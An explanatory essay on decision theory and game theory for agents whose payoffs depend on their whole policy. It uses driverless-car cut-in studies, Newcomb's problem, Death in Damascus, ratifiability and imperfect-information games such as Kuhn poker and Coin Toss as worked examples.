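# Decision-making when others respond to an agent's whole policy: Bayesian rationality, game theory and their limits

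## What does it mean to respond to a policy rather than an action?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. Game theory studies how several agents should choose when the result for each depends on what the others do. Both fields distinguish an action, which is one thing done at one moment, from a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in every situation the agent could face. Game theorists usually call a policy a "strategy". In most standard single-agent theory, only actions affect what happens next. But people, firms and computer programs often respond to an agent's policy, or to their best guess at it, and then the agent can gain or lose because of what it would have done in situations that never came up.

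*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a driverless car picks at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style of driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips, so careful driving looks like the better choice. Now suppose that thousands of these cars are on the road and all of them always drive carefully. Other drivers learn, from reading about the cars or meeting them, that they rarely take risks, and start cutting in. Trips get much longer, and some of the safety benefit is lost.

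Some invented numbers illustrate the mistake. Let c be the share of days on which the car is careful, and suppose that other drivers know c. Counting accidents as lost minutes, a careful trip takes 30 + 12c minutes and an aggressive one takes 34 + 12c, where 12c is the time lost to people cutting in. At c = 1/2, the experiment finds 36 minutes on careful days and 40 on aggressive days. Careful trips are 4 minutes shorter, as they would be at any other value of c. But the average over all days is 34 + 8c, so a car that is always careful averages 42 minutes and one that is never careful averages 34. The company needed to compare policies, but its experiment compared two actions under a single policy.

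The right policy depends on the size of the reaction. If 12c were replaced by 3c, the average would be 34 − c, and always driving carefully would be right.

There is decent evidence that drivers do react. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 25,906 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's driverless cars and found 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of the Waymo and 3,172 of a driver cutting in front of another human. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human, and most of the difference remained when only cars at similar speeds were compared. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they expect to give way, or they may have got used to its smooth braking. Either would be a response to the policy. The study can't rule out another explanation, that the Waymo stays further behind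 the car ahead and so leaves more room to cut in. Drivers would then be responding to what they can see on the road at that moment. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% of cut-ins, against 14.4%), and the data don't measure the loss from a cut-in, so the study can't show whether the true figure is closer to 12c or 3c.

Surveys point the same way, though people may not act on their stated intentions. In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020), drivers in China and South Korea said they were more inclined to bully automated vehicles than human drivers.

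### The basic concepts

Several of the small examples below come from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). This monograph translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

Braking now is an action, while "brake if someone cuts in, and hold your speed if the road is clear" is a simple policy. A policy that never randomises is a pure strategy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry stresses that a pure strategy covers every occasion on which the player has to choose.

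Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action that leads to an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.7, and otherwise to one worth 0, has an expected utility of 7.

Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise its probabilities when it learns something. The new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

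P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in the left or the right room, and a sensor that is correct 85% of the time indicates the left room. The probability that the object is there rises from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second independent reading of "left" raises it to about 0.97. A Bayesian agent, in the sense used here, updates its beliefs in this way and then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

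The children's game matching pennies illustrates all the game-theoretic terms. Two players each put down a coin. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 from the second, and if they differ, the second wins 1 from the first. A policy of playing heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4 is a mixed strategy, because it leaves the action to chance. If the second player does this, the first expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from heads and −0.2 from tails. The first player's best response, the policy that maximises their expected payoff given what the other player does, is therefore always to play heads.

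A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players choose heads half the time. If the second player puts down her coin first and keeps it covered, the first player must choose without knowing whether it shows heads or tails. Situations that a player can't tell apart when he has to act, such as these two, form an information set, and his policy must assign the same probabilities to his actions in all of them.

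Even in this small game, judging actions is different from judging policies. Against an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal probability, both choices are equally good in every round. But a player who therefore always plays heads will lose every round once his opponent notices.

### The assumption that the car breaks

Theories of a single agent usually assume that the agent's next observation depends only on the history so far and its latest action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points to this structure in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, where each observation and reward is a function of the latest action and of past actions, observations and rewards. With h for the history, a for the action and o for the next observation, the agent needs only the probabilities P(o | h, a), which do not include the policy. If two policies have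 led to the same history and now pick the same action, the next observation has the same probabilities under both, even if the policies would have acted differently in other situations.

This fails in the car's case. Suppose two cars have made identical trips and are now braking gently on the same street. One belongs to a fleet that is always careful and the other to a fleet that is careful on half its days, and other drivers know which is which. With the invented numbers, the first car can expect to lose 12 minutes to drivers cutting in, and the second 6. The history and the action are the same, so P(o | h, a) has no single value until the policy is specified too. Bell and colleagues build their formal model on this dependence on the policy.

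Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, make the same complaint about reinforcement learning in general. They list predictors, markets, users and institutions among the things that form expectations about an agent and respond to them. Other parts of the world don't respond to expectations. Wet asphalt, for example, responds only to the braking, and Bell and colleagues themselves think that most real situations depend only partly on the policy.

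### How a policy reaches the other side

An agent can announce its policy and bind itself to it. The theory of commitment starts from the case where others can verify both the policy and the binding, and so respond to the true policy. Usually they have only the announcement. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 volunteers repeatedly crossed in front of a slow self-driving vehicle. Printed instructions had told them that a safety passenger would abort the crossing if they were in danger. The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose, and that they would not have walked so aggressively without this safeguard. They were responding to what the passenger would do, and checking whether the printed promise was true.

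Reputation works through repeated play, in which others see an agent's actions and infer its policy. They therefore always respond to an estimate of the policy, which can be poor for anything that happens rarely. In the model that Soni and Fox use, a vehicle negotiating with a pedestrian always has some chance, sometimes very small, of not yielding. Suppose a pedestrian gives equal probability to two policies, always yielding and yielding 99% of the time. After watching the vehicle yield twenty times in a row, she should raise her probability for "always" only from 0.5 to 0.55, by Bayes' rule, because the other policy would produce the same observations with probability 0.82. She can still hardly distinguish the two policies, although they may call for quite different responses.

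People's estimates of a policy can also become outdated. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* reports on a driver who goes first at stop signs because, she says, "I know that automatic car is gonna stop." Other locals it quotes think the cars have become more aggressive. If they are right, she is responding to a policy the cars no longer follow.

Sometimes there is no shared past, and the other side infers what a player of this kind would do. Someone who meets her first Waymo after reading about them does this, as does a player who works out an opponent's move from the opponent's interests. This also gives an estimate, but the agent may be unable to change it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor puts money in a box or leaves it empty, depending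 on what it expects a person to choose. The predictor might use age, sex and education, which help shape how people decide. In that case, the prediction stays the same if a person changes her way of deciding. But the predictor might also use signs that her way of deciding produces, such as eye movements or neural activity, and then the prediction can change too.

Inspecting the agent's program comes closest to giving the other side the true policy. Bell and colleagues note in a footnote, however, that someone who holds the source code may not be able to work out the exact action probabilities from it. That person can still estimate them by running the program many times and counting the actions, and the estimate improves with more runs. If the other side is a copy of the program, it needs no estimate, because it follows the same policy by construction. Demski and Garrabrant treat copies and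 trustworthy predictions as one open problem for decision theory.

The last route is selection or training, where somebody keeps, drops or alters policies according to how they perform. A journalist who had questioned Waymo about its cars' behaviour said in a public radio interview (WRVO, 2025) that the company had deliberately made them "more confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic. A developer in this position judges the policy by an estimate, since it sees the policy only in the situations that trips and tests happen to produce. But it changes the true policy, including the parts it has never observed.

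Whichever route applies, people may also simplify the policy they are responding to. Bell and colleagues expect humans to use a rough model of a car's policy even when a detailed one is available.

### When an ordinary model is enough

Some of these cases need no new theory. If the others react only to the agent's past actions, and the agent can model that reaction, it can add the record of those actions to its description of the current situation, called the state in reinforcement learning. The next observation then depends on the state and the action, as is usually assumed, and the agent faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting over time.

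Garrido-Merchán works this through for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. The agent only has to track its own last move, so there are only two states, even though this looks like a textbook case of an opponent responding to the agent's character. Ordinary planning can therefore find the best policy. If each round counts for 0.6 times as much as the one before, always cooperating is worth 7.5, always defecting 6.5, and alternating between defection and cooperation 7.81, the most any policy can achieve. If each round counts for 0.8 times as much as the one before, always cooperating is best, at 15, compared with 13.89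 for alternating and 9 for always defecting.

If the state includes the full history of play, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Two players with two actions each can produce four results per round, so there are over a million possible histories after ten rounds. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) limits this growth by letting players condition only on a fixed number of recent rounds. According to a lemma in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), an agent facing opponents with such a limited memory loses nothing by limiting its own memory in the same way.

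The company with the driverless cars could use this method if other drivers learned about the cars only by meeting them. The state would include the fleet's recent record, and an aggressive trip would take 4 minutes longer today but lead to slightly fewer cut-ins later. A single new car planning only for itself could not do the same, because its own record is empty and the drivers around it already have expectations from other cars of the same make. Garrido-Merchán adds that the method is exact only if the agent's possible models of its opponents include the true one, and that it fails badly when the opponents are themselves still learning.

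The other side is responding to the policy itself if it could treat two policies differently when they have produced the same actions so far and would differ only in some situation that has not yet come up. It could do so if it has read the agent's code or predicted its behavior well, and then no record of past actions will capture its response. If it must treat the two policies alike, adding past actions to the state is enough to model its response.

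In cases of the second sort, the odds the agent faces depend on how it chooses, so it is no longer obvious that there is a well-defined best choice. If there is one, it is also unclear whether it is a choice of action or of policy. With the invented numbers for the car, always driving carefully was the worst policy available, even though careful driving was the better action on every day.

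## What changes when payoffs depend on the policy?

Bell and colleagues' model, the Newcomblike decision process, has the same parts as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how the state changes, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. But both rules can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on the state and the action. The model puts no limits on how the environment reacts, whereas game theorists usually assume that the other players choose best responses. The drivers around a car, for example, may react out of habit or misjudge the risk of a crash.

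Most of what changes already shows up with a single state and a single choice. Let π(a) be the probability that policy π gives to action a, and let q_π(a) be the expected payoff of a while the agent is following π. The value of the policy is the sum over all actions

V(π) = Σ π(a) q_π(a).

The payoff q_π(a) is defined even for an action that π never takes. It is what the agent would get by taking that action once while the environment still responded to π.

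In an ordinary decision problem, q doesn't depend on π. V is then a weighted average of fixed numbers, so it is linear in the probabilities. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so randomising can never do better than the best deterministic policy. If q does depend on π, changing the policy changes the numbers as well as their weights, and this argument fails.

With two actions it is easy to separate the two effects. Let p be the probability of the first action, and let q₁ and q₂ be the payoffs of the two actions at that p. As p rises, V changes at the rate

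V′ = (q₁ − q₂) + (p q₁′ + (1 − p) q₂′),

where a dash marks a rate of change. The first bracket compares the actions under the current policy, and the second is the effect of the environment's reaction. For the driverless car, where V is a trip time and lower is better, the first bracket is −4 minutes and the second is +12, so V rises at a rate of 8. The company's experiment measured only the first bracket.

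### Three small examples

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and nothing otherwise.

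Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs and a predictor that knows the agent's policy but not which action she will draw from it. If she one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The transparent box always contains 5. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, so

V = p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Always one-boxing is the best policy and is worth 10, while always two-boxing is worth 5. Yet under any fixed policy, two-boxing is better by 5. The first bracket is −5 and the second is +10, so this is the car's problem with different numbers.

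In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, Death will come for a man tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already chosen a city by predicting what the man will do. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death again knows only the policy, and goes to Damascus with the same probability p as the man. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. Staying then pays 10(1 − p) and fleeing pays 10p, so

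V = 20p(1 − p).

Both deterministic policies are worth 0, but tossing a fair coin is worth 5. In an ordinary problem, a mixture of two policies worth 0 would also be worth 0. Here the mixture raises the expected payoff of each action to 5, because Death can match the man at most half the time. Randomising is therefore strictly better, even for someone who cares only about expected payoff.

The last example has no story, but one can imagine an inspector who fines an agent for departing from an even split between two actions. The fine is 100(p − 1/2)² whichever action the agent takes, and the first action also earns 1. This gives

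V = −100(p − 1/2)² + p,

which is highest at p = 101/200, where it is 0.5025. At that policy the first action pays 0.9975 and the second pays −0.0025. The agent should still take the second action 49.5% of the time, because taking it any less often would raise the fine by more than it gained.

### Policies that survive their own adoption

An agent who has settled on a policy can ask whether some other action would be better given that policy. Richard Jeffrey introduced this test into decision theory as ratifiability. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) uses a formal version in which a choice is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility once the agent takes into account that she has made that choice. Bell and colleagues define two versions. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest q_π of all available actions. It is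 weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes have the same q_π, even if some action it never takes has a higher q_π.

Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, since it takes only one action in each state. The strong version is more demanding, and in these examples it picks out one policy each time:

| Example | Best policy | Its value | Strongly ratifiable policy | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
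| Newcomb's problem | p = 1 (one-box) | 10 | p = 0 (two-box) | 5 |
| Death in Damascus | p = 1/2 | 5 | p = 1/2 | 5 |
| Fine for an uneven split | p = 101/200 | 0.5025 | p = 1 | −24 |

With the fine, the best policy isn't weakly ratifiable, because the two actions it mixes have different payoffs. The first action is always better by 1, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take it, which is among the worst policies available. An agent who keeps moving towards the better action ends up there and pays a fine of 25. The two brackets explain the whole table. A mixture of two actions can be ratifiable only if the first bracket is zero, and optimal only if the two brackets sum to zero. In Death in Damascus, both brackets happen to be zero at p = 1/2.

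A decision problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent who uses the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable. Choosing a with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, because both actions then have an expected payoff of 2/3, even though every other policy has a higher expected payoff. In a symmetric game like this one, where the opponent's policy always equals the agent's, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium if both players use it.

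Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the process is continuous, meaning that transitions and rewards change gradually with the action probabilities. The proof is short for two actions and one state. If the first action is at least as good as the second at p = 1, then always taking the first is ratifiable. If the second is at least as good as the first at p = 0, then always taking the second is ratifiable. Otherwise q₁ − q₂ is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1, so by continuity it is zero at some p in between. The two actions are equally good at that p, so the policy is ratifiable.

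For larger problems the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For any policy π, we can freeze the environment in the form it has when it responds to π. The frozen environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so it has at least one optimal policy, and any mixture of its optimal policies is also optimal. This links each π to a set of optimal policies. If these sets change with π in a suitably continuous way, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set. Such a policy is optimal in the environment it brings about, as strong ratifiability requires, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it performs well.

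If payoffs change discontinuously with the policy, there may be no ratifiable or optimal policy. Halpern describes a predictor that puts $1,000 in either a red box or a blue box, choosing the one it expects the agent not to take. Taking red with probability 1/2 is ratifiable. But suppose the predictor also puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomise at all. Then an agent who randomises would do better to take red for certain, and one who takes red for certain would do better to take blue, so no policy is ratifiable. No policy is optimal either. Taking red with probability 0.99 is worth $990 and with probability 0.999 it is worth $999, but taking red for certain is worth nothing because the predictor then puts the money in the blue box.

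Halpern proves that a ratifiable act exists if randomising carries no penalty and isn't itself evidence about the state of the world. Both conditions can fail, and philosophers disagree about what to do then. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a Mean Demon that has tried to predict the agent's act and punishes her if it was right, with a loss of 50 for one act and 100 for the other. If she can't randomise, neither act is ratifiable. Skyrms thinks that an agent who foresees this may as well take the act with the highest expected utility by her current beliefs. Another proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry credits to Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett, is to compare how far each act is from being ratifiable. Someone about to take the first act would gain 50 by switching, and someone about to take the second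 would gain 100, so the first is the better choice. Wolfgang Schwarz also thinks that a decision rule should be able to recommend an act even when none is ratifiable. In one of his examples, Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister kills anyone who ends up undecided. Going firmly to either city is clearly better than staying undecided, although neither choice is ratifiable.

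### Why Bellman's equation fails

Planning in a Markov decision process usually relies on Bellman's optimality equation. Under this equation, the value of a state under the best policy equals the highest value any single action can achieve there, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. If some action has a higher value than the one a policy selects, the agent can improve the policy by switching to that action.

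In Newcomb's problem the best policy, one-boxing, is worth 10. Under that policy the opaque box is always full, so two-boxing would be worth 15, and the equation would require 10 to equal 15. An agent who switches to two-boxing for this reason gets only 5, because two-boxing is worth 15 only while the predictor expects her to one-box. The equation evaluates one action at a time and holds everything else fixed, so it omits the second bracket.

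The best policy can also depend on where the agent is likely to start. Suppose an agent starts in room B with probability b, and otherwise in room A. In room A she can take 5 or leave it. In room B she has nothing to decide, but she receives 10 if her policy is to leave the 5 in room A. Taking the 5 has an expected payoff of 5(1 − b) and leaving it has an expected payoff of 10b, so leaving it is better whenever b is above 1/3. A Markov decision process always has one policy that is best from every starting state. Here the best policy depends on b, and it can require an agent in room A to give up 5 for a payoff she could have received only in room B. Aryal and colleagues take problems of this kind as a reason to evaluate whole policies directly.

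### Which standard is rational?

In Newcomb's problem, then, one-boxing is optimal and two-boxing is ratifiable. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey with 39.0% for two-boxing and 31.2% for one-boxing.

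The two classic positions disagree about which probabilities to use. Let s be the state of the opaque box, and let u(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in that state. An evidential decision theorist maximises Σ P(s | a) u(s, a), so the act counts as evidence about the box. A causal decision theorist maximises Σ P(s) u(s, a), because the act can't change what is already in the box.

Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time. The evidential calculation gives one-boxing an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. With the original amounts, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. In the causal calculation, if x is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever x is.

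The best argument for causal decision theory is that choosing is a way of bringing things about. The box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, and either way she gets an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. Treating acts as evidence can also go badly wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a world where a parasite makes people unwell and also fond of cats. Someone offered a kitten would enjoy petting it and wouldn't be infected by doing so. But people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite, so an evidential theorist should refuse, which seems to avoid bad news rather than harm.

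The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that anyone in front of the boxes would still do better to take both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they can also agree that a person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction. They would still call the act itself irrational.

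This narrows the dispute considerably. On both the causal and evidential views, a company that chooses how its cars will drive before other drivers have formed their expectations should choose the policy with the highest V. The two views differ on what someone should choose after the prediction has been made.

Some philosophers defend one-boxing even then, without treating every correlation as a reason to act. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) defend functional decision theory, which holds that an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best result. If the predictor has worked out what that procedure will produce, a different output would have meant a different prediction. In their view the link between choice and prediction is logical, much as two calculators must give the same answer to a sum although neither affects the other.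 The parasite has no such link to the agent's reasoning about kittens.

Their blackmail example shows how this differs from the evidential view. An accurate predictor knows whether a woman's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. It sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Once she receives the letter, paying would be excellent evidence that the house is sound, so an evidential theorist pays. But if 1% of houses have termites, a woman whose policy is to refuse loses $10,000 on average, while one whose policy is to pay loses $10,990, because she has termites just as often and also pays the predictor whenever she doesn't. Here causal theorists and those who judge the policy both refuse.

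The functional view relies on the claim that a different output would have gone with a different prediction, and the meaning of that claim is the view's weak point. Soares and Levinstein concede that stating the theory fully requires explaining what would follow if a procedure gave an output it logically can't give, and when two procedures are similar enough to count as one. Judging policies beforehand doesn't avoid every difficulty either, because one has to specify how long beforehand. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal theorist would recommend two-boxing from any standpoint after birth. The formula V = 5 + 5p applies only if changing the policy changes the prediction.

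Evidential theorists aren't all committed to one-boxing either. Ellery Eells argued that a person who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever information her act could give about the prediction, so the act adds no evidence and she should take both boxes. Similarly, in Bell and colleagues' version, an agent who knows her p knows the chance that the box is full, and the action she draws gives her no further evidence. She reaches a different answer if she treats the choice of p itself as evidence. Everitt and colleagues face the same choice when they extend the theories to sequences of actions. An evidential agent can update on its next action or on its entire policy, while causal theory has only one natural extension. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) finds that Eells's way of reconciling the two theories doesn't carry over easily to problems where each choice makes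 the other look better.

Cooper and colleagues try to reconcile causal reasoning with choosing the policy that was best beforehand. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. Suppose she gives that a probability of 1/2. One-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box if she is the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she is the real agent, so causal reasoning favors one-boxing by $499,500 on average. Cooper and colleagues extend this idea to predictors that don't run simulations, and show that under certain conditions causal reasoning can support the policy that was best beforehand. Their methods require the prediction to depend continuously on the policy. The agent also has to accept that she might be part of someone else's reasoning, which many people will find harder to believe than either answer to the original problem.

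### If the predictor can foresee the coin

In Bell and colleagues' examples, the predictor knows the odds of the agent's coin toss but not the result. They think this is the more realistic assumption for AI, because a program's source code can reveal its action probabilities while its random numbers stay hidden. But in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't make itself harder to predict by randomising. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this case.

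If the predictor is always right about the action, the payoffs no longer depend on the policy. One-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 5. V is still 5 + 5p, but one-boxing now passes the formal test of ratifiability. This wouldn't persuade a causal theorist, because 10 and 5 are what people who take each action receive on average, and taking the second box would still add 5 to whatever is in the other box. When the predictor knew only the policy, the two sides could agree on q_π, because the action carried no information beyond the policy. Now they disagree about the payoffs themselves.

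In Death in Damascus, the coin is useless if Death foresees how it will land, because the man then dies under every policy and V is 0 throughout. Soares and Levinstein work through a case in which the man's life is worth $1,000 to him and fleeing costs $1. Whichever option he is confident he will take, the other looks better. On one causal account of deliberation, he keeps revising his beliefs until he is indifferent, which happens when he gives staying a probability of 0.5005. If he then tosses a mental coin with that bias, the toss looks random to him, but Death can predict it, so the man dies in whichever city the toss selects.

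The man would do well to pay for a coin that Death cannot predict. The blog post *Dicing with death* discusses a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which a small fee lets him decide by such a coin, cutting his risk of death from about 1 to 1/2. But if he currently thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, causal reasoning gives him a 50% chance of surviving without the coin, so the fee looks like a waste. Ahmed regards this as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Brad Armendt, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, argues that unstable problems of this general kind pose no difficulty for the theory, and Halpern accepts that the best act by causal reasoning may bring regret and still be right. Ahmed's case seems strong against a causal theorist who refuses the fee, since the man knows before choosing that those who refuse it nearly always die.

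The coin's value depends on how well Death can foresee the result. If Death foresees it with probability k, and otherwise knows only the odds, the coin is worth V = 20(1 − k)p(1 − p). A fair coin is still best for any k below 1, but it is worth only 5(1 − k), so the man should pay up to 5k to replace it with a fair coin whose result Death can't foresee.

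## Why can a move in a game of hidden information not be judged alone?

Newcomb's predictor and Death are imaginary, but a poker player who faces a bet responds to his opponent's whole policy in a similar way. He can't see her cards, so he asks which cards she would have bet with. His reply therefore depends partly on what she would have done with cards she doesn't hold. Hiding her cards is enough for this to happen, even if nobody can read her code or foresee her choices.

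Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to check by hand. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling of Static Opponents in Imperfect-Information Games*, gives the rules. The deck is a King, a Queen and a Jack. Two players put $1 each into the pot and get one card each. The first player can bet another $1 or check. If she bets, the second player can call by matching the bet, and the higher card then wins the pot. If he folds instead, she takes the pot and neither player sees the other's card. (If she checks, he can bet in turn.)

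Suppose she bets and he holds the Queen. Calling wins him $2 if she has the Jack and loses him $2 if she has the King, while folding loses $1. He should therefore call if the probability of a Jack is above 1/4. If she always bets with a King, and bets with a Jack with probability b, Bayes' rule gives

P(Jack | bet) = b / (1 + b),

which is above 1/4 when b is above 1/3.

The value of the same bet with a King depends on how often she would bluff with a Jack. If she bluffs less than a third of the time, an opponent with the Queen folds and she wins $1. If she bluffs more than that, an opponent with the Queen calls and she wins $2. An opponent with the Jack folds either way, so betting the King is worth $1 on average in the first case and $1.50 in the second.

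She can't bluff with every Jack to get her Kings called, because he would then call with his Queens and her bluffs would fail. Betting a Jack loses her $0.50 on average if he folds his Queens and $2 if he calls with them, while giving up loses $1. In an equilibrium where she always bets her Kings, she bluffs with a third of her Jacks and he calls with a third of his Queens.

In chess, the right move is the one that leads to the best position. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this rule fails when information is hidden, because the value of a decision also depends on what the players would have done in situations that didn't arise.

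### Coin Toss

The dependence can also extend to payoffs in a part of the game that the players can no longer reach. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a game called Coin Toss. A fair coin is tossed, and only its owner sees how it lands. She can sell the coin or play. Selling earns her $0.50 if the coin shows heads and costs her $0.50 if it shows tails. If she plays, another player guesses which side landed up. She loses $1 to him if he is right and wins $1 from him if he is wrong. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses.

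Let q be the probability that he guesses heads. Playing is then worth 1 − 2q to her with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. If she knows q, she sells whenever selling is better, so her average payoff is

W(q) = ½ max(0.5, 1 − 2q) + ½ max(−0.5, 2q − 1) = |q − ¼|.

He should therefore guess heads 25% of the time, which limits her average winnings to $0. She averages $0.75 if he always guesses heads and $0.25 if he always guesses tails.

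If the selling prices are swapped, so that selling costs her $0.50 with heads and earns her $0.50 with tails, the same calculation gives W(q) = |q − ¾|, and he should guess heads 75% of the time. The swap doesn't change anything that can happen after she plays. She can no longer sell by the time he guesses, but the price she turned down affects which coins she would have played. If he looked only at his own decision and kept guessing heads 25% of the time, he would lose $0.50 a game.

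### Where a sensible belief goes wrong

Programs for large games usually compute a rough policy for the whole game in advance (a blueprint), then improve it during play for the part of the game they have reached (a subgame). Brown and Sandholm give Coin Toss a deliberately poor blueprint. The owner plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The guesser says heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays her $1. An owner who knew his policy would sell with heads and play with tails, getting $0.50 on average in each case.

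Suppose he now tries to improve his guessing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a coin she plays shows heads is

(½ × ¾) / (½ × ¾ + ½ × ½) = 0.6.

With a 60% chance of heads, guessing heads wins him $0.20 on average and guessing tails loses him $0.20, so he decides always to guess heads. If she follows the blueprint, this earns him about $0.19 a game, counting the games in which she sells. But if she knows he will always guess heads, she can sell every heads coin and play every tails coin. She then averages $0.75 a game, more than she could get from the blueprint with its pointless forfeits.

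His arithmetic is correct, but the ¾ and the ½ describe a policy that she is free to change, and his new policy gives her a reason to change it. Once she does, the probability of heads after she plays is 0. Brown and Sandholm call his method unsafe subgame solving.

A better estimate of her policy would not be enough for him to work out how often to guess heads. In equilibrium she plays heads and tails equally often, so the correct belief is that heads has a 50% chance. Every guess is then equally good, as in matching pennies, so that belief alone is no reason for him to guess heads 25% of the time rather than always. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors.

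### When an action's value depends on how often it is played

The same difficulty defeats the kind of lookahead that chess programs use. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate it with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 if either player chose Scissors. If a player uses the three actions with probabilities r, p and s, her opponent's expected payoffs are

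- 2s − p from Rock,
- r − 2s from Paper,
- 2p − 2r from Scissors.

All three are zero only at r = 0.4, p = 0.4 and s = 0.2. With any other policy, at least one is positive and the opponent can win.

In equilibrium each of her own actions is worth 0 too. A program that looks one move ahead and fills in the equilibrium value of each resulting position therefore gets three zeros, which don't distinguish the best policy from any other. The zeros hold only at that best policy. Suppose she plays Paper twice as often as Scissors and varies r, against an opponent who knows her probabilities. At r = 0.43 his best reply is Paper, so her Rock is worth −1. At r = 0.37 his best reply is Scissors, so her Rock is worth +2. The whole policy is worth −0.05 in the first case and −0.1 in the second, and it reaches 0 only at r = 0.4. As with the fine for an uneven split, an action's value under the current policy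 is a poor guide to how often to take it.

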